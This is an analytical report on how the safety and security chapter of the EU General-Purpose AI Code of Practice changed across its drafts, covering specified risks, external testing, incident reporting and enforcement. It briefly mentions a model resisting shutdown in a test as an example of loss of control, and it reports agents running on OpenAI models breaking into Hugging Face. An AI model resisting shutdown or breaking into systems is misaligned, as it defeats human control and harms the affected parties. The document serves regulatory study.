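# How the Safety and Security Chapter of the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Changed Between Its Drafts

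## The AI Act, the Code and its four versions

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that developers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. These models include the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's announcement *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), published with the final text on 10 July 2025. Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every provider of a general-purpose model. The third, on safety and security, concerns only the few companies whose models fall into the Act's most capable class.

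The experts published three drafts before the final text, and the safety chapter changed each time. The versions differ on which risks every developer must assess, who tests a model before its release, what a developer must report after an accident, and what the public can read. The experts narrowed some duties, expanded others, and dropped a few from one draft before restoring them in another form.

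### What the Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024. It covers many kinds of AI, but one chapter deals only with general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The Act classes some of these as models with systemic risk. It defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and can spread at scale along the value chain. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps).

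Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the provider of a model with systemic risk has four duties on top of those that apply to all general-purpose models:

- It must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and the provider must document the results.
- It must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use.
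- It must keep track of serious incidents and report relevant information about them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office is the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. National authorities receive the report too, where appropriate.
- It must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

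Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an event in which an AI system leads to death, serious harm, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law.

These duties are short and general. Article 55 does not list risks that every provider must examine, set any deadline in days, or require providers to publish anything. Under its last paragraph, any information the authorities obtain, including trade secrets, is subject to confidentiality rules.

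Article 55 also does not settle who must do the testing. Recital 114 comes closest to an answer. In the European Commission's online text, it calls for adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before an EU law's articles; courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. A provider that tests only with its own staff can cite this wording, and so can a drafter who wants outsiders involved, because it names both options. Any firm requirement to bring in outsiders therefore had to come from the Code.

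### What a voluntary code adds

Codes of practice were added to the Act late, during the closed negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. Article 56 tasks the AI Office with encouraging and facilitating the codes, and sets out what they should cover. For systemic risks, they should identify the type, nature and sources of the risks and set out measures and procedures for assessing and managing them. Those measures must be proportionate to the risks and take account of their severity and probability.

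A provider that signs the Code (a signatory) may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55 until a harmonised standard exists. A harmonised standard is a technical norm that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. The Act grants providers that follow one a "presumption of conformity", meaning they count as compliant with the obligations the standard covers. Article 55 attaches no such presumption to the Code, but the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes offer.

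Providers that do not sign owe the same four duties. They must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses case by case. Cutting text from the Code therefore never removes a duty from the Act. If the drafters cut a deadline, signatories must still report without undue delay, but they and the AI Office no longer have a figure for how long that is. The practical force of Article 55 depends heavily on such details, because a regulator can check compliance with a specific figure far more easily than with a general term such as "undue".

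Meta made the opposite complaint, that the Code contains too much, when it refused to sign in July 2025. Its Chief Global Affairs Officer, Joel Kaplan, objected to legal uncertainties and to "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Recital 114 gives Kaplan's claim about scope some support on external testing, but the claim is weaker against the Code as a whole because Article 56 expressly calls for measures and procedures that Article 55 does not spell out.

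### Commitments, measures and the documents they produce

The final text is organised mainly into commitments, which state duties in general terms, and measures under each commitment, which set out what the signatory will do. Commitment 8, for example, covers who inside a company answers for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret that commitment, describes its three measures. Measure 8.1 requires a provider to define and allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Measure 8.2 requires the provider to give the people who hold these responsibilities staff, money, information and computing power. Measure 8.3 concerns a healthy risk culture.

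The second draft had a third level, key performance indicators (KPIs), which were measurable targets attached to a duty, such as a deadline or a percentage. Article 56 asks for KPIs only "as appropriate", so the drafters could leave them out, and they did so from the third draft on.

A signatory records most of its work in two documents. The Framework describes how the signatory assesses and mitigates systemic risks across all its models. The Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, sets out one model's risks, the mitigations in place and the reasons for releasing it. The allocation of responsibilities under Measure 8.1, for instance, belongs in the Framework because it does not vary from model to model. Neither document is public by default, so publication is a separate duty, which also changed between drafts.

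Several other terms recur in all the comparisons:

- Specified systemic risks are the risks that every signatory must assess whatever its model looks like. The second draft called them "selected systemic risks".
- An independent external evaluator is a person or body that tests the model from outside the provider's control and without financial dependence on it. Earlier drafts say "external assessor".
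- A similarly safe or safer model is one that the signatory judges no riskier than a reference model already accepted as safe. Such a model is exempt from some duties.
- A near miss is a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not.

### How the drafting went

According to the European Commission's description of the timetable, the AI Office opened the process on 30 July 2024 with a call for participants. It selected independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs and divided the work among four groups. The chairs' opening statement in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that one group dealt with transparency and copyright, while the other three dealt with the identification and assessment of systemic risk, its technical mitigation, and its governance. The safety chapter developed from the work of those three groups.

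Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, including companies, academics, civil society organisations and representatives of the member states. They could comment in writing and speak in the working groups. Because the Code is addressed mainly to model providers, the European Commission also arranged workshops in each drafting round where providers could discuss the text directly with the chairs and vice-chairs. The chairs did not announce workshops for civil society organisations and companies that build on other firms' models until the third draft. This difference in access is a reason to look closely at changes that providers wanted, but it does not prove that any given change came from them.

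The first written consultation, which ran before any draft existed, drew 427 submissions. The chairs then published the four versions on these dates:

- The first draft came out on 14 November 2024. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) gave participants until 28 November to comment, two weeks in all, with working-group meetings and a plenary in between. The chairs received 354 submissions.
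- The second draft followed on 19 December 2024, three weeks after that deadline, with comments due by 15 January 2025. It drew 336 submissions.
- The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025, and comments closed on 30 March.
- The final text dates from 10 July 2025.

The counts for the first consultation and the first two drafts come from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They measure only the amount of feedback, so they cannot show why a particular clause changed.

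In the opening statement to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs called their text a work in progress. They wrote that they had had little time since the feedback on the first draft and had concentrated on clarifications and essential details. A clause that disappeared after December 2024 may therefore have been a commitment the drafters withdrew, or a quick first attempt they had expected to replace. The third draft was the last one open to written comment. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described it as the start of the final drafting round, and the general public saw the changes the chairs made between March and July only in the finished Code.

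The US government objected during the same months. On 11 February 2025, between the second and third drafts, Vice President JD Vance warned at the AI Action Summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and he criticised European technology rules in particular. In April, after the third draft, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose adopting the Code in its existing form. The timing does not show that either objection changed a clause. In its account of the third draft, the Commission attributes the revisions to feedback on the second.

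The timetable slipped more than once. At the opening plenary in autumn 2024, the European Commission expected to present the final Code in April 2025; by November the date had moved to May. Article 56 set a legal deadline of 2 May 2025, and EPRS (2025), from the European Parliament's research service, noted that it had passed without a code. The chairs finished the final text ten weeks late, 23 days before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. If no code could be finalised by that date, the Commission could have imposed common rules through an implementing act, a binding measure that it adopts under powers the law gives it.

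### Matching the numbers

The numbering of duties changes from version to version, which makes the texts hard to compare. External assessment, for instance, is Commitment 16 in the second draft and Commitment II.11 in the third. The final text has no separate commitment for it, but covers testing by outsiders before release in Appendix 3.5 and access for outside researchers after release in Measure 3.5, under post-market monitoring.

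| Duty | Third draft (March 2025) | Final text (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | II.1 | Commitment 1 |
| Identifying systemic risks | II.3 | Commitment 2; list of specified risks in Appendix 1.4 |
| Analysing risks, including model evaluations | II.4 | Commitment 3 and Appendix 3 |
| Security of the model | II.7 | Commitment 6 and Appendix 4 |
| Model Report | II.8 | Commitment 7 |
| Allocating responsibility | II.10 | Commitment 8 |
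| External assessment | II.11 | Appendix 3.5 and Measure 3.5 |
| Serious incidents | II.12 | Commitment 9 |
| Protection of staff from retaliation | II.13 | Within Measure 8.3 |
| Publication | II.16 | Measure 10.2 |

The third draft has sixteen safety commitments and the final text has ten. That drop does not reliably show what was lost, because several duties moved into another commitment or an appendix.

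### The position in late 2026

Euronews (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies were among the first to sign. The September 2026 version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier copy of the list included the company Accexible, which is no longer on it. The page gives no reason for the change, but it says some signatures may take time to appear.

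The safety chapter applies to fewer companies than have signed the Code, because several signatories are small firms that do not train models near the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the chapter as optional for such providers. Most of the best-known American developers have signed the Code, but one refused and another signed only part of it.

Meta refused to sign the Code and had still not signed at the end of July 2026, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, a plan it announced in July 2025, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). xAI therefore has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means, and Meta has to do so for safety and security as well.

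The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, so none of these companies faced a penalty under the new rules in the first year. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, the Commission must wait until August 2027. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office may now request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines. Article 101 of the Act caps those fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German trade-press report, adds that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, and that it is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

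The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the EU authorities, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies and concerned training data and copyright. The other covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. External evaluation and post-release monitoring are two of the duties that changed most between the drafts.

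In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents. The Commission wanted to know how many there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their practices in response. The newsletter describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other organisations urge EU leaders to go beyond information requests, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The organisations also object that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. This criticism is directly relevant to the Code, where outside evaluation is the main check on what providers report.

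The AI Office still uses the text of 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate tool for demonstrating compliance, and the Commission's page on the Code mentions no revision. The Commission has also issued guidelines on key concepts, such as what counts as a general-purpose model, and the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The report on Commitment 8, of 28 October 2026, interprets the commitment without changing its wording and adds a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

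Until 27 July 2026, Article 56 of the EU AI Act allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union", which might have extended its force beyond the signatories. On that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, came into force and replaced the paragraph that granted this power with one that omits it. The Commission has found the Code adequate, though it can still impose common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

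## How to judge whether a redrafted duty is weaker

What a clause requires of a provider can change greatly with a one-word edit or stay the same when every sentence is rewritten. A fair comparison therefore involves breaking both versions of a duty into parts and comparing each part before deciding whether the new version is weaker or stronger.

### The eight parts of a duty

Measure 1.4 of the final safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) illustrates the parts of a duty well because it is only one sentence long. It requires signatories to give the AI Office unredacted access to their Framework, and to any update, within five business days of confirming either.

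| Part | Question to ask | Answer in Measure 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Which providers does the duty cover? | Every signatory with a model with systemic risk |
| Action | What must they do? | Give unredacted access to the Framework and its updates |
| Trigger | What event starts the duty? | The signatory confirms the Framework or an update |
| Exceptions | Which cases escape? | None |
| Standard of effort | Must the provider succeed, or only try? | Succeed |
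| Deadline | By when? | Five business days |
| Recipient | Who gets the result? | The AI Office |
| Check | How could anyone discover a breach? | By comparing the date of access with the dated changelog that Measure 1.3 requires |

The table also shows a weakness in the duty. The five-day deadline is firm, but it runs from confirmation, and Measure 1.1 lets each signatory describe how it decides that an update is confirmed. The same measure mostly avoids this problem for a new Framework, which the signatory must confirm at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. An update only has to be confirmed "without undue delay" after a review. A redraft that cut five days to three would look stricter but change little if it also loosened the rules on when an update counts as confirmed.

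Some parts of a duty are set outside its clause. The second draft's preamble provides for simplified compliance, where appropriate, for small and medium enterprises. Recital (h) of the final text extends this to small mid-cap enterprises, the next size up, so a redraft can change who must act without changing the wording of a measure.

### Five verdicts

The test for each part is the least that a provider could do and still comply. What a careful company would do anyway is irrelevant, since it would do that under either text. Five verdicts are possible:

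- **Reduced:** a provider could comply with the new text while doing less than the old text required, and no other clause or law fills the gap.
- **Tightened:** a provider that did only the minimum under the old text would breach the new one.
- **Clarified:** the wording changes, but the minimum does not.
- **Moved:** the same duty, with the same force, now stands somewhere else in the Code.
- **Mixed:** some parts of the duty became weaker and others stronger.

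If a redraft weakens some parts of a duty and strengthens others, an assessment has to identify which are which. Counting the changes doesn't show whether the duty is weaker overall, because one new exception can outweigh a shorter deadline and a better-informed recipient combined.

Under the condition about other laws, Article 55 makes up for a cut to the Code only where it requires the same specific thing. For example, all three drafts state in the preamble that a gap in the Code does not absolve providers of responsibility for systemic risks. The final chapter's recitals omit this statement, but the omission is not a reduction, because the duty in Article 55 remains. Article 55's general duty to mitigate risk does not make up for the loss of a more specific duty. If it did, no cut to the Code could count as a reduction.

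Vague wording makes it hard to state the minimum a duty requires. A provider cannot choose the least demanding reading, because Recital (i) of the final text requires readers to interpret every measure in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and the second draft contains a similar instruction. The minimum is therefore the least a provider could do under a reading it could defend before the AI Office.

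### An invented provider

In this fictional example, Provider X has signed the Code and has two models with systemic risk. Model A has been on the EU market since spring 2025, before the final text appeared in July of that year, and X is about to release Model B. The two models score the same on biology tests, which measure how far a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Model B scores much higher on cyber tests, which measure how well a model finds and exploits flaws in software.

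Several exemptions in the Code depend on how closely a new model resembles an older one, and a clause can require that comparison for the whole model or for one risk at a time. Measure 3.5 of the final text, for example, exempts a model from one duty only if it is similarly safe or safer "with regard to the same systemic risk". Under that wording, X might be exempt for biology, provided Model A meets the criteria for a safe reference model, but X's cyber results would count against an exemption for cyber. If the comparison covered the whole model, X would be exempt for both risks or for neither.

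The dates matter too: the grace period for older models, which runs until August 2027, covers Model A but not Model B.

### "Unless", "where necessary" and "are encouraged to"

Suppose the Code said, "Signatories will send the AI Office their cyber test results before release." No version contains this sentence. It would require X, a signatory, to send the office its results for Model B before release.

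Adding "unless the model is no riskier than one already on the market" changes the exceptions, but sending remains the default. X needs a reason not to send, and Model B's cyber scores make it hard to argue that the model is no riskier.

"Where necessary to assess systemic risk" changes the trigger instead. Nothing is due until someone decides that the results are necessary, and in practice X decides first. It may conclude that the Model Report already contains enough information for the AI Office. To object, the AI Office would have to argue that results it has not seen are necessary.

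The wording "Signatories are encouraged to send" sets no required standard of effort. A Signatory can send nothing and still comply, so the deadline and the recipient no longer matter.

All three additions weaken the invented duty, and the last removes it completely. In the real drafts, whether such a phrase weakens a duty depends on what it replaced. Commitment II.11 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires external assessment before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The corresponding measure in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already contained the words "as appropriate", which may give signatories more room to avoid the duty than a defined exception does. Similarly, an encouragement weakens a duty only if the earlier draft imposed one. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* encourages signatories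 to report near misses, so the reader has to check whether the first draft required this.

The third draft uses "where necessary" in Commitment II.16, on publication. Both II.11 and II.16 leave their conditions to measures in a separate document, so judging them on the commitments alone would be premature.

### Mistakes that distort the comparison

The second draft's KPIs are the easiest provisions to mistake for duties that were later dropped. They are labelled "potential" in the headings of the safety part, though not in those of the copyright part, and the chairs described them as preliminary. KPI 15.4, for example, has an external auditor assess the provider's Framework, or the provider's adherence to it, with a positive result, but the commitment above it lets the provider's own staff do these assessments. Anyone who reads the KPI as a duty will wrongly conclude that a compulsory external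 audit was dropped, when the second draft never required one. The comparison should start from the commitment or measure and treat a deleted KPI as the loss of a proposed way to check compliance with it. The chairs wrote that the third draft "sharpened the reporting Commitments" in place of KPIs, and this claim should be checked for each duty.

Text that seems to have been deleted may also have only moved. The first draft covered readiness to respond to serious incidents in Sub-Measure 18.2, under incident reporting, and the second draft moved it to Measure 4.5, under the Framework. The chairs' note on the move wrongly gives the old number as 17.2, which in the first draft covers independent testing after release.

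A duty that has been moved may carry less force in its new location. Measures in the final text state what signatories "will" do, while recitals state what they "recognise", so a duty that survives only in a recital is weaker. Recitals still affect the measures. Recital (a), for example, explains that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, which makes the word "appropriate" more specific. The Glossary can also change a duty, since its definitions apply wherever the terms appear. The diagrams in the final text cannot change a duty, because their captions give precedence to the commitments and measures.

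Page counts are a poor measure of protection. The first draft includes boxes of open questions, and the second quotes the Act and explains its own changes at length, but none of this material obliges a provider to do anything. People can also want a shorter code without wanting weaker duties. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed a target of under 50 pages to offset the tendency of rules to accumulate, but he also wanted providers to be more open about what their systems aim for.

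Whether a redrafted duty looks weaker can depend on which earlier draft it is compared with. When the third draft appeared, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the draft's safeguards were "considerably diluted from the first draft", but in the same statement welcomed improvements on the second draft that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from external assessment. Both judgements can be correct because they use different baselines. The second draft had many targets, so almost any later text looks like a series of deletions when compared with it. Most later text looks like an addition to the first draft, which its chairs described as "light in detail".

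Critics and supporters also compare the Code with things other than its earlier drafts. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a paper in the German Bundestag's lobby register, argues the providers' case. It compares the Code with the Act and finds many commitments excessive. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the final text's summary reports with what companies were already publishing and calls them a significant improvement, which could be true whether or not the duties were weakened between drafts.

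Judging whether a duty became weaker means comparing each version with the one before it, then the first draft with the final text, and reporting both results when they differ. A duty that disappeared in March and returned in July has a different history from one that never changed, even if comparing the first draft with the final text gives the same result for both.

None of the drafts was binding, so "reduced" means that the drafters proposed less at a later stage than at an earlier one, not that the public lost a protection it once had. Even adherence to the final text is not, under its own terms, conclusive evidence of compliance, so the AI Office could accept that a provider followed every measure and still find that it fell short of Article 55.

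### Does a broad duty protect more than a narrow one?

Drafts are hardest to compare when a vague duty becomes specific, or the reverse. The first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing" before release. A later clause that lists the cases in which testing is required is narrower as written, but it may lead to more tests.

The argument for specific duties is that a reluctant provider finds them harder to evade. Brundage welcomed a second-draft commitment to work towards giving evaluators deeper access to models, but he doubted that it would have much effect without KPIs or any clear incentive to exceed the bare minimum. A provider could comply with a promise to "work towards" something for years without achieving it. To show that testing was not "sufficient", a regulator must win a technical argument against the company that knows the model best.

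The case for broad duties is that specific ones are often wrong. For the highest risks, one KPI in the second draft set the engineering hours for elicitation (drawing out everything a model can do during a test) at 75% of those spent on the provider's largest internal non-safety project. Brundage calculated that a big company would need to nearly double its engineering staff or drastically cut its other work, since that one project might employ hundreds of people. The lobby-register paper objected that fixed percentages lock in current methods when better techniques or automation might do the job. That objection holds here, although the industry has an obvious interest in fewer numbers. Hours measure input, and the chairs' own drafting principles warned against unnecessary proxy metrics.

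A target can also distort what it measures. KPI 15.2 called for Framework assessments to "yield a positive result". Brundage pointed out that many honest assessments should have mixed results, and that such a target rewards companies for making them look more positive.

Both dangers arise with Provider X. If the Code required two named cyber tests, X would comply by running them, even if Model B did poorly on both but was very good at chaining small software flaws into one attack, which neither test measures. If the Code required only "rigorous" testing, X could run one weak test, call it rigorous, and release the model while the AI Office was still preparing its questions.

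A broad duty protects more than a narrow one only if a regulator is able and willing to contest the provider's reading of it. The AI Office's enforcement powers are still new, so there is little evidence yet that it will. How easily a duty can be checked should therefore carry real weight, but adding a number to a duty does not always improve it. When a broad duty is narrowed, it counts as clarified only if the new text still requires everything that a defensible reading of the old text required. If the new text requires less but is easier to check, the result is mixed. If it requires less and is no easier to check, the duty is reduced.

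Drafters can combine a broad requirement with one that is easy to check. Measure 7.3 of the final text requires the Model Report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, or more if the AI Office asks. A provider could dispute which results are relevant, but it is easy to check whether the report includes five samples.

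## The list of risks every signatory must assess

Every signatory must assess a short list of named risks, which is easy to check, and must also search more broadly for others that its own model might pose. The final list has four entries: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. The first draft had six. Automated AI research was later merged into loss of control, and large-scale illegal discrimination was removed in March 2025.

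Whether a risk is on the list matters because, under the safety chapter, providers analyse only the risks they have identified. For each one, a provider develops scenarios, evaluates the model, estimates the size of the risk and decides whether it is acceptable.

### The four lists

Akin Gump's *EU AI Act in Action*, a law firm's summary of the first draft, names the draft's six types of systemic risk. The table compares them with the lists in the three later versions.

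| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CBRN | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, as "loss of human oversight" | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research and development | Yes, as a separate risk | Within loss of human oversight | Within loss of control | Only as a possible cause of loss of control |
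| Manipulation | Yes, together with persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Number of entries | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

In November 2024, a longer list seemed just as likely as a shorter one. The AI Office's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the feedback survey on the first draft, asked participants which risks the drafters should add first, what makes a risk systemic, and how the Code should treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. This material was never added to the mandatory list, though every version from December 2024 onwards mentions it among the other risks.

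The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* set out the criteria the chairs had used to choose its five risks. Some came from the Act's definition of systemic risk, such as being specific to high-impact capabilities. Others concerned whether the harm spreads quickly, sets off further harm, is hard to reverse, or can come from a few people or events. The practical criteria were that major international frameworks recognise the risk, that a model provider can assess it meaningfully, and that existing work shows at least some aspects can be assessed. Discrimination, which was later disputed, was one of the five risks chosen on these criteria.

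In the same draft, the AI Office questioned whether the list belonged in the Code. "Systemic risk" is a term in the Act, so it must mean the same thing for providers that don't sign the Code. The office suggested that the lists might fit better in its own guidelines, but they stayed in the Code.

The CBRN and cyber entries changed least. The second draft's CBRN entry covered weapons attacks, and the third draft added accidents. The third draft referred to "increasing" the potential impact of such weapons, and the final text added "significantly". This gives a provider slightly more room to treat a small increase as irrelevant.

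### What counts as manipulation

The drafters rewrote the manipulation entry in each new draft. In the second draft, it covered large-scale manipulation that threatens fundamental rights or democratic values, such as election interference and coordinated campaigns that distort public discourse, knowledge and behaviour.

The third draft shifted the focus from public debate to individual decisions. It described the risk as distorting people's behaviour so that they take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm on a large scale. Its examples included large-scale fraud and the manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers, but no longer election interference.

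That draft also required a provider to assume the risk existed unless it could rule out, "without reasonable doubt", that an AI system built on its model could use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The provider of a fluent language model probably could not have ruled this out.

The final text drops the guide. Samwald and colleagues define the risk as "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition therefore covers a model that could change what millions of voters believe, even if nobody can identify a decision that changed, and a model that could manipulate a single finance minister. It no longer mentions fraud.

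Manipulation is on the list either way, so its definition mainly determines what a provider's assessment must cover. The change from the third draft is mixed. That draft named large-scale fraud as an example, but a provider that leaves it out could now try to defend the omission under the final text. However, a provider that tests only whether its model changes people's decisions, and not their beliefs, would now fall short.

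### What counts as loss of control

The second draft renamed loss of control "loss of human oversight". The third restored the original name because stakeholders had found it clearer. Both drafts described an inability to oversee and control autonomous models. The second linked this to threats to public safety or the realisation of another systemic risk. The third changed the first of these consequences to large-scale safety or security threats and kept the other.

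The final definition is shorter: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It is stricter because it does not mention the scale of the resulting harm. If a model resists shutdown in a test, its provider cannot dismiss the result by arguing that no large-scale threat would have followed. The definition is also clearer, since it lists three abilities that an evaluator can test.

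Automated AI research changed from part of a listed risk to a possible source of one. In the second draft, loss of human oversight expressly included capabilities that could greatly accelerate AI research and lead to unpredictable new models, and the third draft also counted these capabilities as part of the risk. The final text instead lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as one of several things from which loss of control may emerge.

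The first draft listed automated research as a risk in its own right, but the final text weakened the duty to assess it. Suppose a provider's models do most of its research, so fast that its safety staff cannot keep up, but people can still direct, modify and shut down every model. Under the final text, the provider could argue that nobody has lost control, so the loss-of-control entry doesn't apply. It would then have to assess the problem only if it identified it when searching for other risks.

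### How discrimination left the list

The second draft described large-scale illegal discrimination as a risk from a model's propensities, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. Examples included the use of models in high-stakes automated decisions about large numbers of people, and a discriminatory pattern that passes from a model into the many applications built on it. The entry excluded intentional misuse and lawful expression.

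Signatories had to treat this as a systemic risk and include it in their risk identification. Measure 4.2 also required them to define risk tiers for each risk they identified, including one at which the risk would be unacceptable.

The third draft removed discrimination from the list and made it an example in Appendix 1.2, which covers "other types of risks for potential consideration", alongside privacy, freedom of expression and the environment. When the European Commission announced the draft, it described a more streamlined text with "refined commitments and measures" and did not mention the removal.

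Measure II.3.1 of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required a signatory to select any of these other risks for assessment if the risk was specific to its model's high-impact capabilities and the signatory could reasonably foresee the model posing it as a systemic risk. The signatory had to consult Appendix 1.2 only "as appropriate".

The measure used the word "shall", so a signatory that foresaw a qualifying risk had to select it. The chairs' explanatory note was looser, referring to risks that "providers may choose to assess and mitigate in the future". The requirement would have been hard to enforce anyway, because a regulator would have had to show what the signatory could have foreseen.

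The third draft required risk tiers only for the four listed risks, because some stakeholders had said that tiers did not suit other risks. Even a provider that selected discrimination as a risk to assess would therefore have had to do less than before. It would still have had to explain how it would decide whether the risk was acceptable, but would not have had to set a measurable level at which the risk became unacceptable.

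Two parts of the old entry remained, but neither replaces it. "Discriminatory bias" stayed in the list of propensities that can give rise to a systemic risk, and the new manipulation entry mentioned the exploitation of people based on protected characteristics. The manipulation entry would not cover a model that ranks job applicants lower because of their ethnic origin, since that model discriminates without manipulating anyone.

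### The dispute over fundamental rights

The chairs gave two reasons for shortening the list. They wanted it to focus on risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, and they thought other laws dealt better with some of the removed risks. They stressed that they considered those risks serious. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, reports a related argument that responsibility should lie with the companies that build on general-purpose models, because the models' developers cannot know all the ways others will use them.

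The first reason has a firm basis in the Act, which requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Discrimination fits this definition poorly because much simpler software can also discriminate. There was already a hint of this problem in the second draft, where the manipulation entry referred to high-impact capabilities but the discrimination entry referred only to propensities.

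The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, replied a week after the third draft appeared. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that the same definition names fundamental rights, and that Recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination. CDT objects to what it calls a two-stage approach, in which a model must first qualify as a model with systemic risk and each risk must then be traced to the model's high-impact capabilities. CDT would instead look at the scale of the impact, because a widely used model can spread an existing bias through many applications.

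That reply doesn't fully answer the chairs. The definition requires a risk to be specific to advanced capabilities and to have a significant impact on the EU market, and a model's reach can help to show only the impact.

CDT's argument is stronger when it disputes the facts. It cites research on prejudice against African-American English, which found that making a model larger can make it more prejudiced against speakers of the dialect even as it understands the dialect better. This one line of research doesn't establish that discrimination in general grows with capability, but it means a provider cannot assume the opposite without testing.

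CDT also cites the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes breaches of fundamental-rights law. If a model contributes to large-scale illegal discrimination, its provider may have to report the breach, but the third draft did not automatically require the provider to assess that risk before release. The Act does not rule this out, but it is odd, since an assessment before release could prevent some of the incidents that providers would otherwise have to report.

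Appendix 1.2 of the third draft names "risk to the environment" as an example, so CDT is wrong to write that the draft omits environmental risk altogether.

### Do other laws fill the gap?

The chairs named four sets of rules outside the Code's safety chapter that could deal with the removed risks. CDT goes through them and finds gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules on AI systems mostly bind the company that provides or uses a system, not the company that made the model inside it. A system can contain a model with systemic risk and still fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. Even for high-risk systems, only public authorities and some private bodies must assess the impact on fundamental rights.
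- The General Data Protection Regulation can apply to models that process personal data. Whether it applies to a given model depends on a case-by-case assessment of whether the model is anonymous.
- The Digital Services Act requires an assessment of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. A company that only develops models has no such duty.
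- The Digital Markets Act applies to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

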